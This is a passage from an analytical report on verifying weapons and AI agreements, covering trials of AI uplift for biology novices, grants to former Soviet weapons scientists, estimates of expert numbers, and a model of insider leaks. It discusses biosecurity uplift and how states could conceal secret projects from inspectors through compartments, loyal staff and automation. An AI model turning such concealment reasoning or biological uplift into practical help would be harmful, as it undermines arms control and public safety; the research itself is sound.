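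Students usually have a teacher and a working laboratory, which a person acting in secret may lack. The two sides are also partly discussing different weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel mostly studied government programmes to develop weapons that could be produced in quantity, stored and delivered reliably. Jia and colleagues are concerned with individuals who might cause an outbreak with far less. Building a military arsenal could still be difficult for a government even if a small attack had become easier. An agreement between states mainly has to deal with government programmes.

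### What happened when novices used AI models

The dispute has become more urgent because AI models now do very well on written biology tests. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in Hindustan Times, quotes Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, as warning that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells. According to the same article, textbooks alone cannot teach people to work out why an experiment failed.

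Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

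Few people in either group completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI models did so, or 5.2 per cent, and five of the 76 without them, or 6.6 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked virologists, biosecurity specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, what they expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

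| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 40% | 30% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 16% | 8% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, and they overestimated how well the novices would do even without AI. Perhaps they had forgotten how much they once had to learn. This fits the view that experts are partly unaware of their own skill, though the survey included only 17 virologists.

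The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect, so the result does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through most of the procedures.

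Growing cells, a task that specialists usually learn from a mentor, was easier than expected. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent managed it, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. These results support the view that novices can learn some hands-on skills without a teacher. But the participants worked in a laboratory that someone else had equipped, and did not have to obtain materials in secret or combine the tasks into one continuous project.

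A newer analysis blames the models as much as the novices' hands. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study by SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. On one of the core tasks, participants had to make some choices at a computer before they started the practical work. The original trial had credited 56 people with choosing correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone on to use a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded:

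**12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41 per cent**

Among all 60 who had requested materials, the rate was 20 per cent. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because people who recognised bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that wrong information was part of the apparent barrier, and better models could remove that part. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes, but did not test whether this helped new novices in the laboratory.

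AI already helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems and found that those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from such results that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

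Automation might narrow that difference by moving the practical work to machines. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. The person making the request needs less skill, but people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed. The laboratory's published demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells.

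No published trial has yet repeated the laboratory experiment with novices using 2026 models. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected about 7 per cent of an AI-assisted group to complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues reported how often bad advice had misled participants.

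## Former Soviet weapons scientists: a programme aimed at people

None of the three weapons treaties provides for tracking scientists. Governments came closest with grant programmes for people who had built weapons for the Soviet Union. When the country broke up in December 1991, many of these people lost their pay or their work, and Western governments feared that they would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2004 lecture.

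On 14 February 1992 the US secretary of state, James Baker, visited Chelyabinsk-70, one of the two Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories. David Hoffman, a reporter on the trip, recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *Brain Drain* (2010) that the scientific director gave Baker a list of things his staff could make if they had investors, such as artificial diamonds and optical fibres. Three days later Baker and President Yeltsin announced the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which would pay weapons scientists to do civilian research. PONARS Eurasia recounts that in 1996 the laboratory's director, Vladimir Nechai, killed himself after his staff had gone more than five months without pay.

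The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed the ISTC agreement in November 1992, and the centre began funding projects from Moscow in 1994. A sister organisation in Kyiv, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), followed a year later. In 1994 the US Department of Energy also started Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paired weapons institutes with American companies. From 1998 to 2006 the department ran the Nuclear Cities Initiative to create civilian jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities.

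### How a grant worked

*Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit by the US General Accounting Office (GAO) for Congress, describes how the two centres handled proposals. A team of scientists sent a proposal through their institute to their own government, which had to approve it and certify which of them were senior weapons scientists. The centre then passed it to the donors. American officials reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year and generally rejected those in which fewer than half the scientists had senior weapons experience. They also checked proposals for military uses, and rejected one for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads.

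The centres paid the scientists directly, through their personal bank accounts. A senior scientist earned $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian wage was about $4. At $20 a day, a scientist could match an average worker's income for a 220-day year in:

**220 × $4 ÷ $20 = 44 days**

In return, participants gave their names and weapons backgrounds, filled in timesheets and let the centre's staff examine their work. Staff spent a day at the institute at least once during each project. They interviewed scientists confidentially, looked at prototypes and experimental results, and compared timesheets with the financial reports. US Defense Department auditors carried out another 84 audits in 1999 and 2000. The most serious violation officials in Kyiv could recall was a scientist charging for time he had spent in hospital.

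UNMOVIC had great difficulty getting private interviews in Iraq, whereas the science centres held them routinely. But the centres asked about projects that the scientists' governments had already approved, such as work on a cancer drug, so the scientists had little to fear from answering.

The centres had no right to ask what participants did with the rest of their time. They also had to give an institute 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit. The agreements allowed scientists to continue their institute's other research, including nuclear weapons work in Russia. GAO obtained figures for the 6,544 senior scientists on projects funded by the State Department in 2000:

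| Days worked on these projects in 2000 | Senior scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 3,156 | 48% |
| 51–100 | 1,773 | 27% |
| 101–150 | 961 | 15% |
| 151–200 | 447 | 7% |
| 200 or more | 207 | 3% |

The average, using the midpoint of each band, was about 70 days, or a third of a full-time year. A donor could know a physicist's name, background and current project without knowing whether she spent the other 150 days designing warheads. The grant gave her a reason to stay in Russia, but it was not a way to verify her work for the Russian state. The State Department replied that it would be impractical to monitor scientists outside the projects, though it kept in touch with some of them.

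### Access to the biological institutes

In biology, the grants gave donors access that no treaty had provided. Between 1994 and 1999 the United States allocated about $20 million to research projects with former Soviet biological weapons scientists. According to GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), the money helped pay more than 2,200 people, at least 745 of them senior weapons scientists, and gave the donors some access to more than 30 of about 50 non-military institutes. The reciprocal visits that Russia, Britain and the United States had agreed on in 1992 reached far fewer places before they stalled.

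GAO's staff toured six institutes in December 1999. At Vector, the Siberian virus laboratory, they saw one of two large chambers for testing how biological agents behave in the air. An institute in Serpukhov had ten smaller chambers. At Pushchino they visited an animal-testing building that the Soviet defence ministry had built in 1989 for $18 million. Managers told them the institutes had lost up to half their workforce but had tried to keep the senior scientists.

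American officials told GAO that Iran and other countries had been trying harder since 1997 to recruit from the institutes, and that the grants had kept those countries from getting expertise at more than 15 institutes. The second claim is hard to check, and the departments that made it were asking for ten times as much money.

Russia still chose which institutes could take part. Four biological institutes under the defence ministry never submitted a proposal to the ISTC. Like the 1992 agreement, the grants therefore did not cover the places where a continuing weapons programme was most likely to be.

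GAO also warned that the grants might preserve the skills they were meant to redirect. A microbiologist who works with dangerous bacteria on a vaccine project stays in practice and could later move to a closed military institute. This risk is greater if weapons skills fade without practice, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argued nuclear design skills do.

### How many were weapons scientists

The donors could not independently confirm that the people they paid had worked on weapons. The science centres relied on the scientists' own governments to confirm this. In the Energy Department's programme, participants declared their experience, and their institute's director and the responsible ministry certified it. Russia refused to supply résumés. Three officials at American laboratories said Russian law forbade them to ask participants about their backgrounds.

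GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payment records for 97 of the Energy Department's projects. Of the 6,453 people paid, 3,472 (54 per cent) claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to participants. For one project to find useful biological compounds, the department reviewed a list of 27 people, but the project eventually paid 152.

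The finding that 54 per cent lacked weapons experience may not hold for all 16,770 people in the programme, because GAO picked its projects by judgement and could use only those with complete records. Some participants may also have kept quiet about secret work. But 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed and are very unlikely to have built its weapons. Managers at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the money helped them to recruit and keep younger staff.

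Officials at the Livermore laboratory defended paying younger scientists by arguing that weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next. That may be true, but it would justify continuing the programme forever. The State Department had begun to "graduate" institutes that could pay their staff and attract other funding. The Energy Department was still supporting 35 projects at 17 of those institutes, and had no criteria for deciding when a scientist or a country no longer needed help.

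The Energy Department extended its programme to Iraq and Libya. GAO found that 97 per cent of the money spent on the Libyan projects up to May 2007 went to the department's own laboratories for management and oversight.

### Would they have left?

The best evidence on whether grants kept scientists at home is a survey by Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Livermore, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. They surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists from 20 institutes, according to their conference paper *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* Half had received a Western grant, 12 per cent had applied and been turned down, and 38 per cent had never applied. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reported that a fifth of the participants would consider working in a "rogue" state.

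The survey asked whether they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The Wilson Center gives these results:

| Group | Would consider moving |
|---|---|
| Received a Western grant | 12% |
| Never received one | 25% |
| All respondents | 21% |

(Two groups of equal size would average 18.5 per cent, so the overall figure must have been calculated on a slightly different basis.) With about 300 people in each group, the 13-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

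The gap could also have existed before anyone received a grant. Scientists decided whether to apply and donors decided whom to fund, so the recipients may already have had Western contacts and little interest in working in North Korea. Rejected applicants would make a fairer comparison, because they also wanted Western money, but there were only about 72 of them, and the Wilson Center's summary combines them with people who never applied. Grants from Russian sources made no difference to scientists' willingness to leave. This suggests that money alone does not explain the gap, but it is equally consistent with a benefit from working with Western colleagues and with a difference in who applied.

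Nuclear weapons designers are largely missing from the survey because the atomic energy ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes. Among those who took part, scientists who had worked on weapons research were no more or less willing to go than the rest. The State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey, which was meant to evaluate that programme, and some grant recipients may have given the answer they thought the donors wanted.

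Scientists who say they would consider a job in Iran may also never take one. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. He had been the ISTC's first director, so he knew the institutes well but had a stake in the answer. According to Arms Control Wonk, Russian engineers did help Iran's missile programmes, and the full extent of the brain drain is unknown.

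Scientists could also pass on their skills without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe "brain drain through training", in which foreigners came to study at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. A grant might make a professor less likely to move to Iran, but his university could still admit paying Iranian students.

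A programme of this kind can also succeed with most scientists and still leave a serious risk. In a 1996 assessment of the ISTC, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, could do serious damage. Even if grants did cut the share of scientists willing to leave from 25 to 12 per cent, 1,200 out of 10,000 would still be willing to go.

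### Russia's withdrawal

On 11 August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia to leave the ISTC. By the end of 2009 the centre had allocated $836 million and given grants to 73,152 scientists, mostly in Russia. That is about $11,400 per scientist over sixteen years, including equipment and overheads.

According to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*, the Russian government thought the centre's work in Russia was finished, because science funding had risen and most Soviet-era scientists had retired or died. Russian security agencies had also long worried that the centre exposed the country to military and commercial espionage. Iran now makes a similar complaint about nuclear inspections.

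The Moscow office closed in July 2015, and the ISTC moved to Astana in Kazakhstan. That December the remaining members signed a new agreement without Russia. In 2016 the centre gave grants to 1,129 scientists and paid out about $3.5 million, according to the ISTC. Russia could end the centre's visits to its institutes without breaching any arms control treaty, because it had accepted them in return for money it no longer needed. Russia later accused the centre of involvement in a biological weapons programme, a charge the ISTC (2022) called "patently false".

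The United States is now leaving the Ukrainian centre as well. A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 lists the STCU among the organisations from which the country is to withdraw (Federal Register, 2026). The centre's work had already moved some way from its original purpose. In September 2025 it was using European Union money to train medical staff in Azerbaijan to respond to chemical, biological and nuclear emergencies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026).

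## How many people have the skills: estimates for four fields

The donors who paid former Soviet scientists never established how many of them had worked on weapons, and estimates of how many people had done such work were no firmer. In January 1992 Robert Gates, the director of the CIA, told the US Senate that nearly a million Soviets had worked on nuclear weapons research and production. He thought that 1,000 to 2,000 of them were scientists skilled in design, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Both figures could be right, because they count different groups. A comparison of nuclear experts with microbiologists or AI researchers therefore needs figures that cover the same sort of person.

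### Who counts as an expert

People with relevant skills fall into four groups, each smaller than the one before. The first is everyone trained in the discipline, such as chemistry graduates. The second is specialists, who have worked in the branch that a weapon draws on. In chemistry, they might make phosphorus-based pesticides, which are closely related to nerve agents. The third is veterans, who have worked on a weapons programme or, in AI, have helped to train a frontier model. The fourth is integrators, who could lead the whole effort because they know how the parts fit together and can work out which one has failed.

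In theory the groups are nested, so every integrator is also a veteran, a specialist and a graduate. But a bomb programme's payroll also includes guards, drivers, electricians and clerks who never studied physics, and Gates's million must have been mostly such people. An inspector may still want to talk to them, since a driver can know where a secret building is, but they could not build a bomb for another country.

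Counts of experienced people also leave out those who could learn the skills. The three physicists who produced a credible bomb design in the Nth Country Experiment were neither specialists nor veterans when they began, so a count like Gates's would not have included them.

### A million nuclear workers and a thousand designers

Other estimates from the same period fall between Gates's two figures. In November 1992 the British government told Parliament that 10,000 to 15,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union had some knowledge of nuclear weapons production, but that only 2,000 to 3,000 had access to the most sensitive information (Hansard, 1992). The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* cites an estimate by the analyst Van Evera that 3,000 to 5,000 people had experience producing plutonium or enriching uranium. None of these numbers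 is a proper count, since the British statement gives no method and Gates's figures were an intelligence estimate.

Staff who produced fissile material may have posed a greater proliferation risk than weapon designers. In Senate testimony from 1996, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a speaker said that knowledge of weapon design was "sufficiently widespread" that secrecy gave too little protection. The main obstacle by then was getting fissile material. If so, a country trying to build its first bomb needed an enrichment engineer more than a second warhead designer.

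A much larger figure came up at a U.S. Senate hearing in the early 2000s, from a Carnegie Endowment study that put the number of scientists and skilled staff in Russia's nuclear cities at 120,000. Of these, 14 per cent said they wanted to work abroad. Applied to all 120,000, that would be 16,800 people, more than eight times Gates's upper figure for designers. But most of them had never designed a weapon, and some may have wanted jobs in countries such as Germany, not in states seeking nuclear weapons.

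Staff numbers for whole programmes vary just as much. The Manhattan Project employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, most of them building or running the plants that made fissile material. Iraq's nuclear programme employed an estimated 27,000, and South Africa's weapons programme about 400 at its height. These figures may not count enrichment staff in the same way, but the range suggests that a programme's size depends more on its route, scale and speed than on how many skilled people a bomb requires. The United States pursued several ways of making fissile material at once during wartime, while South Africa relied on one small enrichment plant and worked more slowly.

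### Chemists and biologists

The number of Americans trained in microbiology depends heavily on whether medical laboratory workers are included. In about 2023 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the country had roughly 14,000 nuclear engineers, 20,000 microbiologists and 85,000 chemists. More than 300,000 other Americans work in medical laboratories, where many of them grow bacteria every day. Counting them as trained in microbiology would make the biological group more than twenty times as large as the nuclear one, instead of about 1.4 times.

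For chemical weapons, even rough intelligence estimates are missing. *Cooperative Threat Reduction*, testimony from 1996, refers to "tens of thousands of scientists and technicians" in the former Soviet Union who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but does not give separate figures for the three. One of the few usable staff figures dates from the end of the First World War in 1918, when the US Army's main chemical warfare research station employed nearly 2,000 people.

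Industry must employ far more specialists. If we guess that each of the nearly 5,000 chemical sites open to OPCW inspection employs just ten chemists and process engineers who understand its equipment, that makes nearly 50,000 people. Few of them will ever have made a nerve agent, but neither had Aum Shinrikyo's leading chemist before he joined the group, and he learned to make sarin. The group had no one who could turn his laboratory method into a working factory.

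In biology, Gates said that several thousand Soviets had "knowledge and marketable skills to develop and produce biological weapons". If "several thousand" means 3,000 to 6,000, then 5 to 10 per cent of a workforce of perhaps 60,000 had these skills. Nuclear weapons designers made up at most 0.2 per cent of Gates's million. The difference is weak evidence of how hard the science is, because making fissile material takes an enormous industrial workforce, unlike growing bacteria.

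Whether the nuclear or the biological field had more experts depends on who counts as an expert. Gates's figures put more people in the biological group than among the nuclear designers. But the nuclear group is probably larger if we use the British estimate, which counts everyone with some knowledge of weapons production.

### Frontier AI

The leading AI companies are still small for their importance. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026), which cited a Financial Times report based on two unnamed people. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024 (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, 2026). Anthropic's figure is more reliable because the company reported it in a formal filing to the US securities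 regulator.

Most other headcounts are less reliable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, warns that staff figures appear sporadically and that a number reported today may be months old. It has had to fill the gaps by assuming companies kept growing at their recent rate. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* found that market research firms often give higher numbers than the press reports Epoch relies on, and that these firms do not publish their methods. All these totals include sales staff, lawyers and recruiters, who could not train a model.

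Names on technical reports get closer to the people who did the work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the contributors that three companies listed for prominent models:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors | Core share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 | 30% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 | 42% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 | 57% |

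Baker and colleagues caution that the companies use different definitions, and OpenAI's list leaves out the Microsoft staff who managed the computing infrastructure. Google therefore did not necessarily need eight times as many central people as OpenAI. The lists also describe models from 2023 and 2024.

OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it published GPT-4, according to The Information. GPT-4's list of 287 contributors was about three-quarters as long as the payroll, so an outsider could have used the company's headcount as a rough estimate of how many people had worked on the model. In 2026 those 287 people would be about 6 per cent of the staff.

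For integrators, we have only an impression from the entrepreneur Naveen Rao, who has said that perhaps "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train cutting-edge models, according to The Blaze. Salaries are consistent with a small group. Fortune (2025) reported that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year, and that Google DeepMind was reportedly paying some departing staff to stay away from rivals for six to twelve months. But such pay reflects how much a researcher is worth to a company, so we can't use it to estimate how many other people could learn the job.

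The wider pool is larger and more international. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 35,000 computer research scientists in about 2023, and well over a million software developers. China produces more graduates in AI-related subjects than the United States at both bachelor's and doctoral level, and its numbers are growing faster, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates how many work outside those two countries, because it also counts people who have moved to them, such as a French researcher who has worked in California for years.

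### Do the core groups differ as much?

The best available figures for each group are below. They come from different countries and decades, and some are little more than guesses.

| Group | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (US, about 2023) | 14,000 nuclear engineers | 85,000 chemists | 20,000 microbiologists | 35,000 computer research scientists |
| Specialists | 3,000–5,000 Soviet production staff, 1992 (weak) | 50,000 at inspectable plants (very weak) | No good figure | No good figure |
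| Veterans | 1,000–2,000 Soviet designers, 1992 (weak) | Nearly 2,000 American research staff, 1918 (weak) | Several thousand Soviet staff, 1992 (weak) | 287 to 1,254 contributors per model, 2023–24 |
| Integrators | No good figure | No good figure | No good figure | A couple of hundred worldwide (very weak) |

The four fields seem to differ less in their numbers of veterans than in their numbers of trained people, at least if laboratory staff and software developers count as trained. In each field, hundreds or thousands of people had worked on the relevant part of a large programme. If ten companies worldwide each have between 300 and 1,250 people who helped to train a frontier model, AI has 3,000 to 12,500 veterans, minus any who were counted twice because they changed employers. That is the same order of magnitude as Gates's biological figure.

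This doesn't make the skills equally hard to acquire. Chemical weapons work has few veterans today mainly because governments stopped making the weapons. A chemist without the skills might need only some months and a laboratory to learn them. The number of veterans in a field depends on how many programmes governments and companies have paid for, so it is poor evidence of how many they could staff.

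A better comparison would measure how quickly trained people become veterans. The Soviet staff at Stepnogorsk needed years to make the anthrax process work. AI companies appear to absorb new staff much faster. Anthropic's figures imply that at least 82 per cent of its employees in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024. Some were already veterans of other companies, and many are not researchers, so how many people Anthropic has trained itself is unknown. Still, an engineer at an AI company can practise on real models from the first week, while a nuclear engineer in a country without fissile material has nothing equivalent to practise on.

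### The chance that an insider talks

The number of insiders matters for verification because each of them might expose a violation. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how much. Suppose that k people know about a secret project and that each independently has a chance p of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If p is 0.5 per cent, a project with 300 insiders has a 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent, chance of exposure within a year. With 20 insiders, the chance is about 10 per cent in one year and about 63 per cent over ten. On these assumptions, even a tiny project could not count on staying secret for long.

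Baker and colleagues use similar reasoning when they propose whistleblower programmes and interviews for AI agreements. Large groups struggle to keep secrets, and training a frontier model has typically involved hundreds of people. Others could also notice a violation, including people who build data centres, supply chips or handle invoices. But Baker and colleagues also say that a violator could confine the work to a small, carefully vetted group under surveillance.

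The formula depends on the size of the project, so its result is the same whether the country has 2,000 other people with the same skills or a million.

### False leads

The more people a field has, the more false leads inspectors get when they try to screen everyone in it. Suppose a country has 2,000 experts and a screening method flags 1 per cent of innocent people. Inspectors would get about 20 false leads, and a small team could follow up every one. If a million people had the skills, inspectors would get about 10,000 false leads.

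Suppose five people are working on a banned project and the method catches four of them. Among 2,000 experts, 4 of the 24 people flagged would be guilty, or about 17 per cent, compared with 4 of the 10,004 flagged among a million experts, or 0.04 per cent. Inspectors would also have to repeat the screening, because someone who is innocent this year may join a weapons project the next.

This is the strongest version of the claim that scarce expertise makes verification easier. It depends on inspectors starting from a list of people. If they start from a suspicious building, they need to question only those who work there, and the number of people with the same skills elsewhere hardly matters.

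Inspectors might still be able to reach everyone in a small specialised group. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could identify most of the leading researchers in hardware security and give them a chance to report violations. A state that wanted to defeat checks built into AI chips would probably need some of these people. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States had 100 to 200 such researchers, counting graduate students, and another thought Europe had at least 200 serious ones. If inspectors screened 400 such people as suspects, instead of inviting them to report, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about four false leads. Each estimate comes from a single interview in 2024, and neither includes the significant research groups in East Asia.

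Some companies that supply the industry are much larger. TSMC, which makes most advanced chips, and Amazon's cloud division each have around 100,000 employees. Screening all of them with the same false-positive rate would produce about 1,000 false leads per company.

Informants can also supply false leads. Baker and colleagues recommend financial rewards for whistleblowers but recognise that rewards could encourage people to invent accusations, so they suggest paying only when inspectors can confirm the claim independently. That would discourage some liars, but inspectors would still have to investigate each accusation.

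### South Africa as a test

The 0.5 per cent figure is much too high for South Africa. Suppose its weapons programme, with a peak staff of about 400, had an average of 300 insiders over 15 years, or 4,500 person-years. If each insider had a 0.5 per cent chance a year of exposing the programme, the chance that nobody would expose it is 0.995⁴⁵⁰⁰, or about one in six billion.

We can turn the calculation round and ask what value of p would give the programme an even chance of avoiding a leak for 15 years:

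**(1 − p)⁴⁵⁰⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.015 per cent a year**

That is about one thirty-third of the invented figure. It is uncertain, because a single programme with no leaks is compatible with many rates. At 0.07 per cent a year there would still be a 4 or 5 per cent chance of no leaks, and the true rate could have been close to zero. In the model, a leak means only an insider going to inspectors or the public, but foreign governments knew a good deal about South Africa's programme through satellites and spies.

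The conclusion about AI depends almost entirely on which rate is right. The chance of exposure within a year for teams of different sizes is:

| Insiders | At 0.5% each | At 0.015% each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 85 (GPT-4's core contributors) | 35% | 1% |
| 300 | 78% | 4% |
| 1,254 (Gemini's contributors) | 99.8% | 17% |

There is no good reason to expect AI researchers to behave like South African bomb engineers, because many AI researchers change employers often and speak freely in public. But a government that wanted to break an agreement could choose loyal people and move them to a closed site, as the Soviet Union did with its weapons designers. It would not have to use the existing staff of an open company.

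The Soviet biological programme fits the model even less well. If it had an average of 30,000 insiders, half the highest estimate of its workforce, during the 16 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, it would have had an even chance of staying secret only if each insider's chance of exposing it was about 0.00014 per cent a year. That is roughly a hundredth of South Africa's rate, at which insiders should have exposed the Soviet programme four or five times a year. Iraq's record suggested that larger programmes leak sooner, but the Soviet programme had tens of thousands of insiders and stayed secret for longer than South Africa's, which had hundreds.

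### Why insiders are not independent

The formula assumes that each insider's chance of speaking out is independent of the others'. In a real programme, insiders often all stay silent for the same reason. Soviet weapons scientists, for example, all faced the same secret police.

Another invented example assumes that half of all secret projects are in open countries, where each insider has a 1 per cent chance a year of talking, and half are in countries so repressive that nobody ever talks. The average rate is still 0.5 per cent. For a project with 20 insiders, the chance of exposure in a year is about 9 per cent, almost the same as before. With 300 insiders, it is about 48 per cent instead of 78, and it never rises above 50 per cent however many people the project employs. Extra insiders add little to the chance of exposure when they all face the same threat, and the most repressive governments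 may be the ones that inspectors most want to check.

Dividing a secret project into compartments reduces the number of people who know enough to expose it. If only one in ten of 300 employees knows what the project is for, the model should use 30 insiders, and the chance of exposure falls from 78 to 14 per cent. Most Manhattan Project workers did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. Inspectors can partly overcome this problem by asking staff about small facts and comparing the answers with the state's declaration. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees check the parts of a declaration that concern their own work, since a person can notice a false statement without knowing that it conceals a violation. They accept that enough secrecy and loyalty could still defeat the method.

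Shared loyalty can keep people silent without any threat. South African bomb engineers believed they were defending a besieged country, and programmes tend to recruit people who already agree with their aims. Those who do leak secrets may not take them to inspectors. Klaus Fuchs passed secrets to the Soviet Union that helped it build the bomb, but he did not inform the public.

People who have kept a programme secret can also all start talking at once. Hussein Kamel's defection prompted the Iraqi government to reveal its own secrets, and people from Syria's chemical programme became more useful to inspectors after Assad fell. A model with a fixed annual rate of disclosure does not account for such events, which produced some of the largest disclosures in Iraq and Syria.

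Baker and colleagues point out that automation could make an AI project easier to hide by reducing the number of people it needs. Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If a project that once needed 300 people needed only 20, its chance of exposure in the first example would fall from 78 to 10 per cent. So far Anthropic has used the extra capacity to do more work, and its staff has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, but a state trying to keep a project secret would have a stronger reason to use automation to replace people.

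## What explains the differences: expertise, material, dual use or politics

Headcounts of experts depend so much on definitions that they cannot explain on their own why states verify nuclear, chemical and biological agreements so differently. Three rival explanations point to the material a weapon needs, to how closely military and civilian technology overlap, and to politics. The cases to be explained are these:

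| Case | Spread of expertise | Physical inputs | Verification | Role of interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Physics widespread, weapon designers few | Scarce fissile material | Material accounting, seals, inspections | No express right |
| South Africa | About 400 staff at the peak | Enriched uranium from one plant | Reconstruction of past production | Staff explained losses, officials hid the bombs in 1992 |
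| Libya | Few people able to run centrifuges | Nearly all imported | Drum counts, samples, tracing of purchases | Witnesses abroad corrected Libya's account |
| Iraq, nuclear | An estimated 27,000 staff | Scarce fissile material | Very broad inspection powers | A defector exposed the calutrons |
| Iraq, biological | Apparently a small staff | Imported growth media, cultures that regrow | Much the same powers, but UNSCOM never closed the case | Officials denied the weapons work until 1995 |
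| Chemical convention | Chemists in every industrial country | Mostly common | Declarations, plant and challenge inspections | Express right, with an official present |
| Biological convention | Biologists widespread, weapons skills disputed | Common | None | None |
| Former Soviet scientists | Thousands of specialists | Not the target | Checks on funded projects only | Confidential, about those projects |

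As the chemical treaty's interview rule suggested, inspectors' right to question staff does not depend on how scarce experts are. Inspectors had wider powers over people only in Iraq, after it had lost a war.

### Expertise

Some people explain the differences in verification by how widely the relevant skills have spread. They argue that inspectors need a limited number of places to watch, and that there is no such limit when the skills are common. This argument correctly predicts strict checks on nuclear weapons and none on biological weapons.

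Scarce expertise explains neither the verification of chemical weapons agreements nor how verification changed over time. States tightened both chemical and nuclear verification as the relevant skills became more common. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but provided for no inspections. The world had far more chemists by 1993, when states agreed to let inspectors into their chemical plants. Nuclear skills had also spread by 1997, when the Additional Protocol gave the IAEA more access.

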